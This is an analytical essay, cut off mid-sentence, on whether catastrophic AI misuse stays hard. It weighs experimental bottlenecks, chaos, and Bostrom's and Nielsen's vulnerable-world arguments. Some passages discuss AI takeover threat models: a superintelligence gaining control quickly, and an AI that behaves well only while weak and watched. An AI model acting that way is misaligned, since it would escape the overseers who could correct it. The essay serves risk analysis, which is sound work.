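# Are Catastrophic Acts Inherently Hard? Arguments for Calm about AI Misuse and the Evidence for Them

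## The question and the terms it needs

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. It includes fraud and attacks on computer networks, but the gravest fear is of a catastrophe, which here means an event that kills very many people. Few people have ever been able to attempt one, because an attempt required rare expertise. Experts are expensive to hire and slow to train, and most have no wish to kill anyone.

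Artificial intelligence might end that scarcity. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of AI systems that outdo Nobel Prize winners in most fields. If anyone could hire a few of those geniuses for a modest fee, would mass harm become easy, or would something else still prevent it?

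A reassurance argument supports the second answer, that a catastrophic act stays unlikely because of how the world works, even if intelligence is abundant. It assumes that AI will become clever enough, so doubts about that are a separate matter.

### Intelligence, knowledge and the ability to act

Everyday talk of "intelligence" combines several things that can exist separately. In a narrow sense, intelligence is skill at choosing what to try next. Knowledge is what people have already established. The ability to act includes having access, materials, money and permission. Luuk (2026) builds a formal model on much the same division in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*.

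A team building a bridge may have money, an approved site and a full engineering library, and still have to choose one combination of deck, towers and cables out of thousands. The team lacks only judgement about which designs are worth trying, and a cleverer team would find a good design sooner.

The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State failed for lack of knowledge. The new suspension bridge twisted apart in a fairly light wind on 7 November 1940. Its designer, Leon Moisseiff, was a leader of the profession, and his design met the requirements of accepted theory, according to *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, by the state's transport department (WSDOT). That theory treated wind as a minor matter. Federal investigators concluded that engineers understood aerodynamic forces poorly and needed to test models in wind tunnels. But four months after the collapse, J. K. Finch, a professor of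 civil engineering at Columbia University, reviewed a century of suspension bridge failures and remarked that the profession had simply forgotten its earlier troubles with wind. A sharper reader might have found some of the missing knowledge in libraries and used it, but the rest had to come from wind tunnel tests.

Italy's planned bridge across the Strait of Messina, between Sicily and the mainland, has lacked official approval, which even a brilliant designer cannot grant. In December 2025, objections from the Court of Auditors set the project back eight months, according to Il Post's *Il progetto del ponte sullo Stretto è tornato indietro di otto mesi* (2025). By October 2026, the national public works council had unanimously given a favourable opinion, but the project still needed approval from a committee of ministers and then another review by the auditors, according to Calabrò (2026),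 in *Ponte sullo Stretto, Ciucci a StrettoWeb*.

Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little by hiring more pilots. He proposes asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, meaning how much being smarter helps with a task and how soon. He lists five things that can limit those returns: the speed of the outside world, missing data, systems too chaotic to predict, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He still writes that he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very smart people would solve much faster.

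The comparison with bridges doesn't hold for permission, because a bridge company asks for it and waits, while someone planning a mass killing asks nobody. A law therefore restrains that person only as far as other people enforce it. But that person also can't safely advertise for staff, consult rivals or test models in the open, as a bridge company can.

### The arguments for calm

The main reassurance arguments are these:

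- Experiments are slow, because cells, materials and machines run at their own pace however clever the person watching them.
- Some things nobody can predict or compute, so planning cannot replace trial and error.
- A large project has many steps that must all succeed, and each one lowers the chance that the whole thing works.
- Practice and secrecy conflict, since people gain practical skill by repetition and from one another, and both attract notice.
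- The people capable of mass harm rarely want to commit it, though Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), fears that AI will give their ability to people who do.
- Defenders have AI too.
- Humanity is numerous, scattered and hard to wipe out.

These arguments do not all support the same conclusion. The argument from the toughness of the species is about extinction, which is much more extreme than catastrophe. An event could kill a hundred million people without putting humanity at risk of extinction, so this argument is very weak evidence about the odds of a catastrophe. The argument from motive is about how many people try to cause one, while the arguments from slow experiments and failed steps are about how many of them succeed.

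### The vulnerable world and recipes for ruin

The possibility that some immensely destructive technology is also easy counts against all seven. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, for beneficial technologies, and others have been shades of grey, for mixed blessings and moderate harms. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom adds that people cannot un-invent a technology. Nobody has drawn a black ball yet, which he attributes to luck rather than care.

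Bostrom's main illustration is an alternative history of the atomic bomb. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Later work showed that a weapon needs material that is very difficult and expensive to produce, and when Bostrom wrote, only nine states had such weapons, thanks partly to treaties. "We were lucky that making nukes turned out to be hard," he writes. He imagines that a few household objects had been enough. Szilard could have explained the danger to his colleagues, which would have spread the secret, or kept quiet and persuaded nobody. Others would have found it anyway. Even in the version that Bostrom calls optimistic, many cities are destroyed before governments bring the materials under control.

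The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, no mechanism reliably solves global problems, and motives vary so widely that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, which today is more than a billion people, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. An event far smaller than this could still be a catastrophe, and civilisation could be devastated in this sense without humanity coming close to extinction.

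Bostrom's hypothesis also covers arms races that reward whoever strikes first, small harms that add up, and accidents. For misuse by individuals and small groups, a more destructive act can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to carry out. A weapon that destroys one city at a time would devastate civilisation only if it were so easy to make that hundreds of people used it. If a single use could kill billions, the world would be vulnerable even if each attempt took a small team a year of work. "It would still be difficult" is therefore an incomplete reply, because how difficult the act has to be depends on how much one success destroys.

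Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The story of the easy bomb supports only that modest position. Physicists discovered how difficult one weapon was to make and had no control over that difficulty, and the story gives no estimate of what else the urn holds.

In *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen defines "recipes for ruin" as simple, easily implementable but catastrophic technologies, and wonders what dangerous things a person could make with the advice of an oracle that understood all possible science. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), an essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), he asks whether any technology that is cheap and easy to make and deploy could end humanity or kill more than 90 per cent of it. His question is narrower than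 Bostrom's because a black ball, as Nielsen points out, could also be something expensive and difficult.

Much of the 2025 essay is an exchange with an imagined sceptic, who first argues that developers will train AI systems to refuse dangerous requests. Nielsen answers that armies, open-source groups and idealists will each draw the line in a different place, so somebody will build systems that do not refuse. The sceptic then suggests that perhaps nothing so destructive can exist. Nielsen concedes that nobody knows for sure but thinks there is a considerable chance that something can, which is a judgement more than an argument. When the sceptic objects that the information is already in the scientific literature, Nielsen replies that much of it may be, but that drawing scattered findings together is a large part of what an outstanding scientist does, and that safety will depend more on refusals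 as AI gets better at it. When the sceptic doubts that anyone wants the end of the world, Nielsen points to a long history of groups that did. Most of them were not especially competent, and he worries that AI will make competence more widely available.

He fully accepts the objection that the danger comes from scientific ingenuity in general, not from AI as such. AI matters because it could quickly discover things that might otherwise have taken centuries to find, or never been found.

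According to Nielsen, the best sceptical response is to concede most of this but argue that institutions will adapt. On this view, people will meet smaller problems first and deal with them, as they did with the hole in the ozone layer, and they will have AI to help. Nielsen grants that this approach has worked for thousands of innovations and expects it to keep working in the short term, but he doubts that it can keep pace with a sudden jump in capability. Bostrom has a similar worry about international agreements. They can take decades to negotiate, but protection could be needed very soon after a danger becomes clear, or even before, if governments cannot explain the danger without spreading it.

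Neither of them shows that such a jump will come. Nielsen acknowledges that the case rests partly on toy models and heuristic arguments, and says people disagree because some need more of that kind of reasoning than others to be convinced.

### Inherent and maintained barriers

Distinguishing two kinds of obstacle makes the dispute over institutions easier to follow. An inherent barrier comes from physics, mathematics or the nature of the task, and it needs no upkeep. A maintained barrier, such as controls on materials, exists only while institutions keep it up, so a budget cut or a war can remove it.

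Nielsen uses fire as a prototype of a recipe for ruin, in answer to the intuition that great destruction must take great effort. One person can start a fire at no cost and cause many deaths and billions of dollars of damage. Yet fires do not end civilisations, partly because of natural limits. Nielsen notes in the 2023 remarks that intense firestorms would be much more common if the atmosphere held a little more oxygen. The other reason is that people continually protect themselves against fire, mostly through the way they build, which is easy to overlook. Nielsen cites an estimate that the United States spent $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still lost $55 billion to fire. The example proves his point that tiny inputs can have terrible outputs, but it supports his strongest sceptic equally well, because people have lived with this easy destructive act for millennia and kept it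 within bounds.

Nuclear weapons are a mixed case too. Physics makes the material hard to produce, and treaties help keep existing stocks out of private hands.

Some barriers that look inherent exist only because of present methods. Amodei expects slow experiments and missing data to limit abundant intelligence at first, but he thinks it will find ways around many such limits over time, for example by inventing laboratory methods that replace work on live animals. He treats physical laws as absolute. Anyone who calls a barrier inherent should therefore say what it depends on, since one that depends on current techniques may not last. Barriers can also depend on accidents of history. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) gives up his earlier view that physics and the state of technology alone determine whether recipes for ruin exist. Whether a disease can cause a pandemic,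 for instance, depends heavily on how well existing immune systems cope with it.

### "It has always been hard"

No private group has ever killed a large share of humanity, and there are two possible explanations. Such an act may be inherently hard, in which case it will stay hard however much AI advances. Or it may have been hard because it required skills that few people had and even fewer wanted to use for killing. If AI made expertise easy to get, that would change. Both explanations predict the same long run of safe years, so that record is not evidence for one over the other.

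Experience can also mislead experts. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US Naval Academy, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. Nielsen retells the episode to show how absurd the bomb seemed to anyone who didn't know some very recent physics.

A subtler argument from the record holds that if ruin were easy, chance would have hit on it by now. Nielsen thinks this underrates the difference between accident and search. The possible arrangements of matter are so numerous that billions of years of accident have tried only a sliver of them, whereas a person who understands the subject can go straight to the promising ones. He sketches a planet where metal dust covers the ground and the air smothers ordinary flames. Its inhabitants have never seen a fire. They would find the idea of a planet-wide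 blaze ridiculous, and their safety record would stay perfect until their chemists learned enough to start one. (Nielsen made only rough checks of the chemistry.)

Earth may be nothing like that planet. Nielsen calls the opposite possibility the Friendly World Hypothesis, which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even with policing and global governance as weak as they are now. He sees a continuum between the two hypotheses and admits that nobody can test either in the usual way, because they concern every technology people might ever invent. He also complains that many technology enthusiasts treat the friendly view as obvious and never argue for it. A reassurance argument at least tries to argue for it by naming an obstacle that keeps the act hard, and evidence can then bear on whether that obstacle would remain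 if expertise became easy to get.

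## Theory: does the need for experiments limit what intelligence can do?

Real-world tests take time and access, and the limit they set on progress is called the experimental bottleneck. The reassurance argument from it has four premises:

- A large new harm requires new knowledge.
- New knowledge requires tests.
- Tests take time and access, and many fail before one succeeds.
- Intelligence does not shorten a test.

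If all four hold, even a brilliant adviser cannot help anyone cause a large new harm quickly. The argument doesn't show that the harm is impossible, or that causing it will still be slow once somebody has done the tests.

Sokolsky (2022) gives an early, plain version of this argument in *Contra EY*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who thinks a superintelligent AI could kill everyone very fast. Sokolsky points out that famous feats of quick engineering built on decades of earlier work. Lockheed designed and built the P-80 jet fighter in 143 days, but people had already been making aeroplanes for forty years. New technologies took much longer. Mass production of an mRNA vaccine came 36 years after the first synthesis in 1984, and LEDs took at least 30 years to get from experiments to commercial lighting. Sokolsky expects an AI, however clever, to need 30 years or more for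 something truly new, because it would depend on people to carry out its tests.

The time people took in these histories can be much longer than the tests required. Amodei uses mRNA vaccines as an example of how lack of support from other scientists can delay a discovery for years. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune defence behind CRISPR, a gene-editing technique, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes in general. A more perceptive reader of the research could have saved much of that time without faster experiments.

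### Luuk's model

Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, states the argument mathematically. He argues against "fast takeoff", the idea that a superintelligent AI could gain overwhelming power within minutes, days or a couple of weeks. The agent in his model is an AI, but the reasoning about tests applies equally to people with an AI's help.

He scores an agent's intelligence (I), knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1, where control means the actions that the agent can actually carry out. Its power to affect the world is then IKC + KC + C, and each term stands for a pathway:

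- **IKC:** the agent discovers something new, which takes intelligence, knowledge and control together.
- **KC:** the agent follows know-how that already exists, which takes little intelligence.
- **C:** the agent simply has power over something important, like a mediocre dictator who inherits an army.

Every term contains C, so doubling an agent's control doubles the total, while doubling its intelligence raises only the first term. With I and K at 0.5 and C at 0.1, the total is 0.175. Doubling I raises it to 0.2, and doubling C raises it to 0.35. Luuk concludes that governments should restrict control and knowledge before they limit intelligence. But he chose the formula's form to fit his view of how the three interact, so the formula isn't evidence for that conclusion. He calls it an accounting device and doesn't offer it as a calibrated law.

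He then lists the conditions for a fast catastrophe:

- **T1:** A superintelligent agent exists.
- **T2:** It knows enough already (T2a) or it does not (T2b).
- **T3:** If it does not, it gains the missing knowledge quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b).
- **T4:** It turns its knowledge into control over something that could cause a catastrophe, quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b).
- **T5:** Enough knowledge and enough control together make it able to cause one.
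- **T6:** Misuse of that ability follows quickly, eventually or never.

A fast catastrophe follows if the agent has the knowledge or gains it quickly, and the later steps are also quick. The experimental bottleneck applies at T3. Luuk argues that if the missing knowledge has to come from physical tests, the agent gains it slowly, which rules out a fast catastrophe. But the delay is months to years, and a person planning mass harm may have years. In a case of misuse, the need for tests therefore delays the harm but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

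To work out how much intelligence speeds up discovery, Luuk imagines an agent with a pool of untested ideas (he calls them hypotheses), of which a fraction r would bring progress. Intelligence becomes a single number, β, between 0 and 1. With probability β the agent picks the best idea in the pool. Otherwise it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of picking a productive idea is therefore

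β + (1 − β)r.

Suppose that one idea in ten is productive, so r is 0.1. A highly intelligent agent with a β of 0.9 has a 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.91 chance of choosing a productive idea. An ordinary agent with a β of 0.1 has a 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 chance. Each test takes both agents the same time, so the intelligent agent progresses 0.91 ÷ 0.19, or about 4.8, times as fast. If only one idea in a hundred is productive, the chances are 0.901 and 0.109, and the ratio is about 8.3. As productive ideas get rarer, the ratio rises towards a limit of 0.9 ÷ 0.1, or 9. If every idea is productive, the ratio is 1, because neither agent can choose a bad one.

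Luuk also ran simulations with 100 real ideas whose values depend on one another. The agent can test some of them only after confirming others. The pool also contains useless ideas, with nine for every real one in the harder settings. A test takes 1 unit of time in a digital setting and 100 in a physical one. Some runs add authorization delays, such as waiting for a second person's approval, to tests of ten key ideas. Those tests then take 20 times as long in the digital setting and 5 times as long in the physical one. The table gives the average time, over 100 runs, that the agent took to make every gain available to it.

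| Setting | Ordinary agent (β = 0.1) | Highly intelligent agent (β = 0.9) | Best possible agent (β = 1) | Speedup from β = 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge in hand, no useless ideas | 22.0 | 12.2 | 11.4 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge in hand, many useless ideas | 97.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 9.4 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with delays | 146 | 51.5 | 50.3 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 902 | 8.9 |
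| Physical, with delays | 10,093 | 1,846 | 1,732 | 5.5 |

Even the best possible agent needs 902 units of time in the physical setting, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Nearly all of that gap comes from the assumption that a physical test takes 100 times as long. At 100 units per test, 902 units is about nine tests in a row, and how long those take in calendar time depends on the particular experiments. If a test takes a week, the best agent finishes in about nine weeks and the ordinary one, which needs about 88 tests, in about twenty months. If a test takes a year, they need about nine years and 88 years.

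In the digital setting, authorization delays slow the highly intelligent agent 4.9-fold and the ordinary one only 1.6-fold. Luuk infers that such delays weigh most heavily on superintelligent agents. This is true in relative terms, because the intelligent agent wastes little time on bad ideas and so has little else to wait for. In absolute terms, the delays add about 41 units of time for the intelligent agent and about 56 for the ordinary one, and the intelligent agent still finishes almost three times as soon. The simulation also assumes that the delays never lapse, but real ones can, because people have to maintain them.

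### Where the ceiling comes from

The ceiling of nine depends on which two agents Luuk compares. He also simulated a "naive" agent with a β of 0.009, and compared with that agent, the ceiling is 100. In the physical setting, the highly intelligent agent finished 55 times as fast as the naive one. The naive agent may be the better comparison for misuse, because the worry is largely about people who start with poor judgement and rely on an AI's instead.

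*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured a quality close to β in 20 AI models. Each model worked on eight open-ended research problems in AI, designing experiments and interpreting the results, while a second AI system, the same in every run, wrote and ran the code. At least two human experts also tried each problem, and the best expert served as the baseline. The study compared how much computing time each model and the expert needed to reach the same score. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert. GPT-4, released in 2023, was about 0.03 times as efficient, so the gain from GPT-4 to Opus 5.5 was roughly 85-fold. In Luuk's terms, this means GPT-4's β was below 0.012, even if Opus 5.5 chose perfectly.

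These experiments ran on computers and gave quick, clear scores, whereas feedback from most laboratory work is slow and unclear. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two models they tested roughly halved, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. They also classified 540 of the models' final designs and found none with a component new to the literature. The results show that judgement about experiments can improve enormously, but not how much of that improvement would carry over to a physical laboratory.

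A bigger assumption is that intelligence changes only which test comes next. Roughly, a project takes

n × t ÷ p,

where n is the number of discoveries it needs one after another, t is the time per test and p is the chance that a test is productive. In Luuk's model intelligence affects p alone, and p can't exceed 1. An agent that already chooses well therefore has little left to gain, and raising β from 0.9 to 1 speeds up the work by 12 per cent at most. If intelligence can also reduce n or t, this ceiling no longer holds. Luuk calls the fixed test time his model's "strongest structural commitment", and in his appendices he considers several ways round it.

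One is to run tests in parallel, whereas the simulated agents test one idea at a time. Luuk answers that parallel tests produce more results but none of them sooner, and that running many takes resources and permission. That is true of a chain in which each test builds on the last, but at any single step, parallel tests can substitute for judgement about which idea to try. If one idea in ten is productive, someone who tests ten at random at once has a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one productive idea (1 − 0.9¹⁰), compared with 10 per cent for a single test.

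Luuk also grants that a superintelligent agent might find quicker substitutes for an experiment or build better instruments. He replies that any new method would itself need checking at the old speed. But he accepts that later tests could then become much faster, and that his simulation doesn't capture this.

An agent might also learn more from each test. In the simulation, each test gives a yes-or-no result about one idea. Luuk argues that richer results would add little, because the best agent already runs almost as few tests as possible. But that minimum assumes one idea per test. If each test could settle three ideas, and none had to wait for the others, the agent would need three tests instead of nine.

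Finally, an agent might work out the answer and skip the test. Luuk's model leaves out knowledge that comes from reasoning alone, so even the best possible agent, which always knows which idea is right, must still test that idea in full. Luuk considers such an agent unrealistic, since nobody with real gaps in their knowledge could choose so well. But an agent with only some of that foresight could still skip some of its tests. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from a description of each one and the results of earlier ones. Models have closed about half the gap between the error of a crude guess, that the next score will equal the last, and the error that random variation makes unavoidable.

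Luuk presents the simulations as an illustration of what follows from his assumptions, not as a model of real AI systems. He lists other things they omit, including competitive races, the reuse of earlier results in new combinations, and projects that mix existing knowledge with experiments.

### Does a new harm need new tests?

Critics of the bottleneck argument mostly say that n or t could be smaller than it assumes. The simplest reply is that existing knowledge may be enough without new discoveries. Nielsen's point about combining scattered findings is a version of this reply. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, a blog essay, goes further. It assumes that no radically empowering discoveries remain, that AI cannot improve itself much and that it persuades people no better than a skilled con artist. It then describes someone giving such a system the goal of making the Earth uninhabitable, and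 argues that speed, memory and superior planning would still make the system dangerous. The essay relies on invented scenarios and gives no odds, but it shows that the first premise of the bottleneck argument needs its own evidence.

Luuk accepts that if existing knowledge suffices, the obstacle moves from discovery to control. The first row of the table is his version of that case. The highly intelligent agent's advantage there is only 1.8, but this is not reassuring, because the remaining task is so easy that the ordinary agent can do it too.

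Sokolsky divides possible catastrophes into those that people could already cause without AI and those that would need long trial and error. On this view, AI adds little to the first kind and can't speed up the second. But some catastrophes of the first kind may be feasible only for a few hundred specialists. An AI that supplied their expertise to others could make such a catastrophe much more likely, even though it requires no new science.

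Another reply is that a better mind would learn more from existing data. Yudkowsky illustrates this in *That Alien Message* (2008) with a story about an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a code that turns out to be a series of pictures from another universe, each about four million bits, arriving once every ten years. From a handful of pictures, physicists work out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky's point is that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He claims that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there is a limit, since one more bit of data cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability, but he thinks this limit is far above anything people have achieved.

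The story also shows why even brilliant people need new data. After the first picture, they scrutinize theories for years and are still left with two. They can choose between them only after seeing the second picture, and the third requires a major revision of the theory they chose.

*Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), a post by a computational physicist, points out that two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of a few trillionths of a newton, billions of times weaker than a gentle breeze. A webcam could not detect this force. It would show two apples falling side by side without moving closer together, which looks like evidence against the idea that masses attract. Measuring the attraction between objects requires a deliberate experiment, and Henry Cavendish needed a delicate balance, a very heavy ball and a cage to keep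 out the slightest draught. The physicist also reveals at the end that the post's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics made without any law of gravitation, so no amount of thought could have found relativity in them.

One commenter objected that relativity might be the simpler theory to a mind fluent in the mathematics, and so a natural first guess. That may be right, and if so, Yudkowsky's claim about what a superintelligence would consider is correct. But building something that works requires knowing which hypothesis is true. The physicist concedes that a real AI would have far more evidence than two pictures.

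Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reply to the bottleneck argument in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first concede that a mind that thinks a thousand times faster than people must still wait for experimental results. Suppose, for comparison, that a shopping trip takes three hours, two of them on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the hour in the shop remains, so the whole trip is only 2.5 times as fast. Even instant travel would make it only three times as fast.

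They then argue that a clever mind would also shorten the hour in the shop. It might find the answer in old observations, think of a faster test, or design one complicated test to replace several simple ones. It could also prepare for every likely answer and skip the test. People already do some of this when tests are expensive. Designers of space probes, for example, work hard to get everything right before launch, while software engineers try things constantly because a failed attempt costs them almost nothing. The Human Genome Project was planned to take fifteen years and finished two years early. Its scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment. The overall saving was modest, but Luuk's fixed test time leaves out this kind of late acceleration.

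The two sides cite different episodes from physics. Yudkowsky and Soares point to general relativity, which wasn't tested on new data until the solar eclipse of 1919. It already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory got wrong, so they say careful thinkers had no need to wait. Luuk cites the Higgs boson, which physicists predicted in 1964 and detected only in 2012. Both examples are sound. Old data can settle a question if they include an observation that separates the rival theories, and otherwise someone has to make that observation. None of these writers measures how often existing records contain what a harmful project would need.

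Digital work weakens the bottleneck argument differently, by making t tiny. Luuk names intrusion into computer networks as a case where his argument is weakest.

### Cures and harms

Amodei agrees that experiments limit what intelligence can do, but he guesses that powerful AI could still deliver the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology in 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, because some experiments must follow others and each takes a minimum amount of time.

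His estimate rests on a small class of major discoveries, mostly tools for measuring or altering living things. About one appears each year, and he thinks together they account for more than half of all progress in biology. He believes more talent could multiply their rate by ten or more. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Many could have been made years earlier, and they often began as small projects that few people took seriously. Many also don't depend on one another, so different teams could pursue them at once. The argument is plausible but not conclusive, because scientists who have made one great discovery also tend to get more money, staff and laboratory space, which partly explains their repeated success.

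Amodei's forecast suggests a test of consistency. If slow experiments will hold back harm, they should hold back cures too, because cells grow at the same rate whatever the purpose of the research. A person who expects AI to defeat most diseases within ten years can't also rely on slow biology for fifty years of safety. Nielsen argues that deep understanding serves both good and bad ends, which is a reason to expect cures and new means of harm to arrive together. Quantum mechanics helped to produce modern electronics and much of molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. Beneficial research can even remove the bottleneck for others, because once scientists publish their results, other people can use them without running the experiments.

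The test applies only to obstacles that cures and harms share. A new medicine has to be safe as well as effective, and regulators have to approve it. Amodei attributes much of the slowness of clinical trials to drugs that barely work, because detecting a small benefit takes a huge study. The mRNA vaccines against COVID worked very well and got approval in nine months. Someone who wants to kill people needs no approval and no proof of safety, so those delays offer no protection. But an attacker, unlike a medical researcher, has to work in secret. A person can therefore consistently expect fast cures and slow harms, or the reverse, but has to name an obstacle that affects only one of them, and the speed of experiments affects both.

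### Who gets to try again

Most tests fail, so a project's prospects depend on how often someone can try again. A medical team whose drug fails can publish the result and start on another, while an attacker who fails may die or go to prison, and the police may notice even a failure in private. The need for experiments therefore limits a single attacker more than an honest laboratory. Failure does not always end an attacker's project, though. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo made several attacks with limited results before the police stopped it.

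Other people can also learn some of what went wrong from court cases and news reports, so the next group need not start from nothing, even if the first never gets another chance. Defenders can learn from the same reports and close gaps before anyone tries again. Nielsen's best sceptic relies on this habit of adapting to smaller problems, which works as long as the early failures of protection are small enough to survive. After a catastrophe, the survivors could still improve their defences, but very many people would already have died.

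Yudkowsky and Soares make a related claim about a different danger in *A Closer Look at Before and After*. They argue that humanity has a single try at aligning a superintelligence, which means making sure that it would not choose to harm people. Researchers can safely test an AI only while it is too weak to kill them, but its alignment must hold once it is strong enough to do so, and no earlier test reproduces that situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to making a colleague, Bob, mock dictator of a town before making him dictator of a country. In the town, Bob's neighbours are watching and can still throw him out, so his good behaviour there is little evidence of what he would do with an army.

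An attacker faces a similar difficulty, because a small private trial does not reproduce the conditions of a large attack. Both arguments depend on the assumption that complicated plans seldom work the first time in conditions nobody could test beforehand. Someone who is reassured by this about misuse therefore has some reason to worry about superintelligence. But a failed attack leaves most people safe and somebody else may try again, whereas on Yudkowsky and Soares's account, a failure to align a superintelligence kills everyone, so nobody can learn from it.

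They also believe that a superintelligence could sometimes do without tests. They reconcile this with their pessimism about first attempts by arguing that engineers occasionally succeed the first time, as with some space probes, when they have a strong enough theory of what they are building. They think AI researchers have no such theory of AI. An attacker's need for trial and error likewise depends on how much of the outcome an AI could predict.

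## Theory: what mathematics shows to be unpredictable or hard to compute

In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially, which limits how far ahead anyone can predict it. This is true even when the system's rules are simple and fully understood, because nobody can measure its starting point perfectly. The measurement error soon makes the forecast useless, however skilled the forecaster.

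### Twelve bounces

AI Impacts, a project that researches the future of AI, demonstrates this with an idealised pinball machine. Three disks stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless board, and the player tries to keep the ball bouncing between them. Each disk has a radius R of 2 cm, and the gap L between disks is 5 cm.

Imagine two launches on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. The balls strike the first disk at slightly different points, and because the disk is curved, its surface faces a slightly different way at each. The two directions differ by an angle of at least d ÷ R, and the bounce doubles that angle. After crossing the gap, the paths are therefore at least

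2L ÷ R × d = 5d

apart. Every further bounce multiplies the error by about five again, and twelve bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 2.4 × 10⁸. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, the width of an atom, grows to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the next disk in the centre while the other missed it.

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, gives the general formula. If an error starts at ε and grows at a rate λ, it stays below a tolerance δ only for a time of about

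T = (1 ÷ λ) × ln(δ ÷ ε).

Because of the logarithm, better measurement helps little. A player who can aim to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces. Aiming a million times more precisely, to within the width of an atom, adds fewer than nine bounces.

AI Impacts treats an atom's width as the finest possible aim, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. For an 80-gram steel ball, the principle alone would allow aim roughly ten million times finer, though the jostling of atoms in the ball and disks would limit the aim before the principle did. The conclusion barely changes, since even that much improvement would add only about ten bounces.

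In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) conclude that some tasks have a "low ceiling", meaning that even a superintelligence could not be very good at them. For example, they say weather simulations become worse than historical averages after about ten days. They add that the statistics of a chaotic system often remain predictable. Nobody can predict whether it will snow in Oslo on a given day three winters from now, but we can predict that the day will probably be cold.

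A limit on prediction restricts a plan only if the plan depends on that prediction. AI Impacts itself points out that professional pinball players avoid the chaotic part of the board by catching the ball with the flippers and shooting it up ramps where they know what it will do. Other planners can also avoid chaos, or make corrections as they go, as a cyclist does in gusty wind. They can also choose plans that work whatever happens, as a builder does by putting a roof on a house without knowing when it will rain.

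Chaos does not prevent ambitious plans in general, since astronauts reached the Moon despite it. It would be reassuring about AI only if people had already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting, which nobody has shown.

Destruction also tends to need less precision than construction; an arsonist, for example, doesn't have to know the path of each flame. Chaos may make the eventual size of a harm impossible to foresee, but the harm could as easily be larger than the attacker intended as smaller. The need to correct course is a better obstacle, because an attacker who must keep watching and acting gives other people more chances to notice, though how much that helps depends on who is looking.

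Heninger and Johnson suggest that chaos in the brain might make people harder to manipulate. It might prevent anyone from precisely controlling a particular person for years, but fraudsters don't need that kind of control. They can approach a thousand strangers and concentrate on the few who reply.

### Unbreakable codes and unbroken ones

Cryptography has one inherent barrier. In a one-time pad, sender and receiver share a random key as long as the message, and combine each letter of the message with the corresponding letter of the key. Claude Shannon proved in the 1940s that this method is perfectly secure, because for any intercepted text, every possible message of that length corresponds to exactly one key, and all the keys are equally likely. So even an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power learns only the message's length.

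The proof applies only if the key is random, secret and used only once, and people have to maintain those conditions. Soviet officials broke the last one during the Second World War by issuing duplicate pages of key, which allowed American codebreakers to read some Soviet messages.

Long keys are awkward to share, so most encryption on the internet depends instead on problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. RSA, a widely used system, relies on the difficulty of factoring. Multiplying the primes 7,919 and 6,841 to get 54,173,879 is easy, but recovering them from the product takes much more work. The gap is immense for numbers hundreds of digits long, although nobody has proved that a fast way to factor them is impossible.

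Published challenge numbers show how far factoring has progressed. The record stood at 829 bits (binary digits) from February 2020 until September 2026, when Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of AI, according to the tracking website *Is RSA broken?* (2026). Sixteen days later, on 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's AI model Claude and published the factors in *RSA-896* (2026). Both relied on better engineering rather than new mathematics. They adapted the software for a well-established method, the general number field sieve, to run on GPUs, the chips that also run most AI.

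For a number N, the work that this method needs grows roughly as

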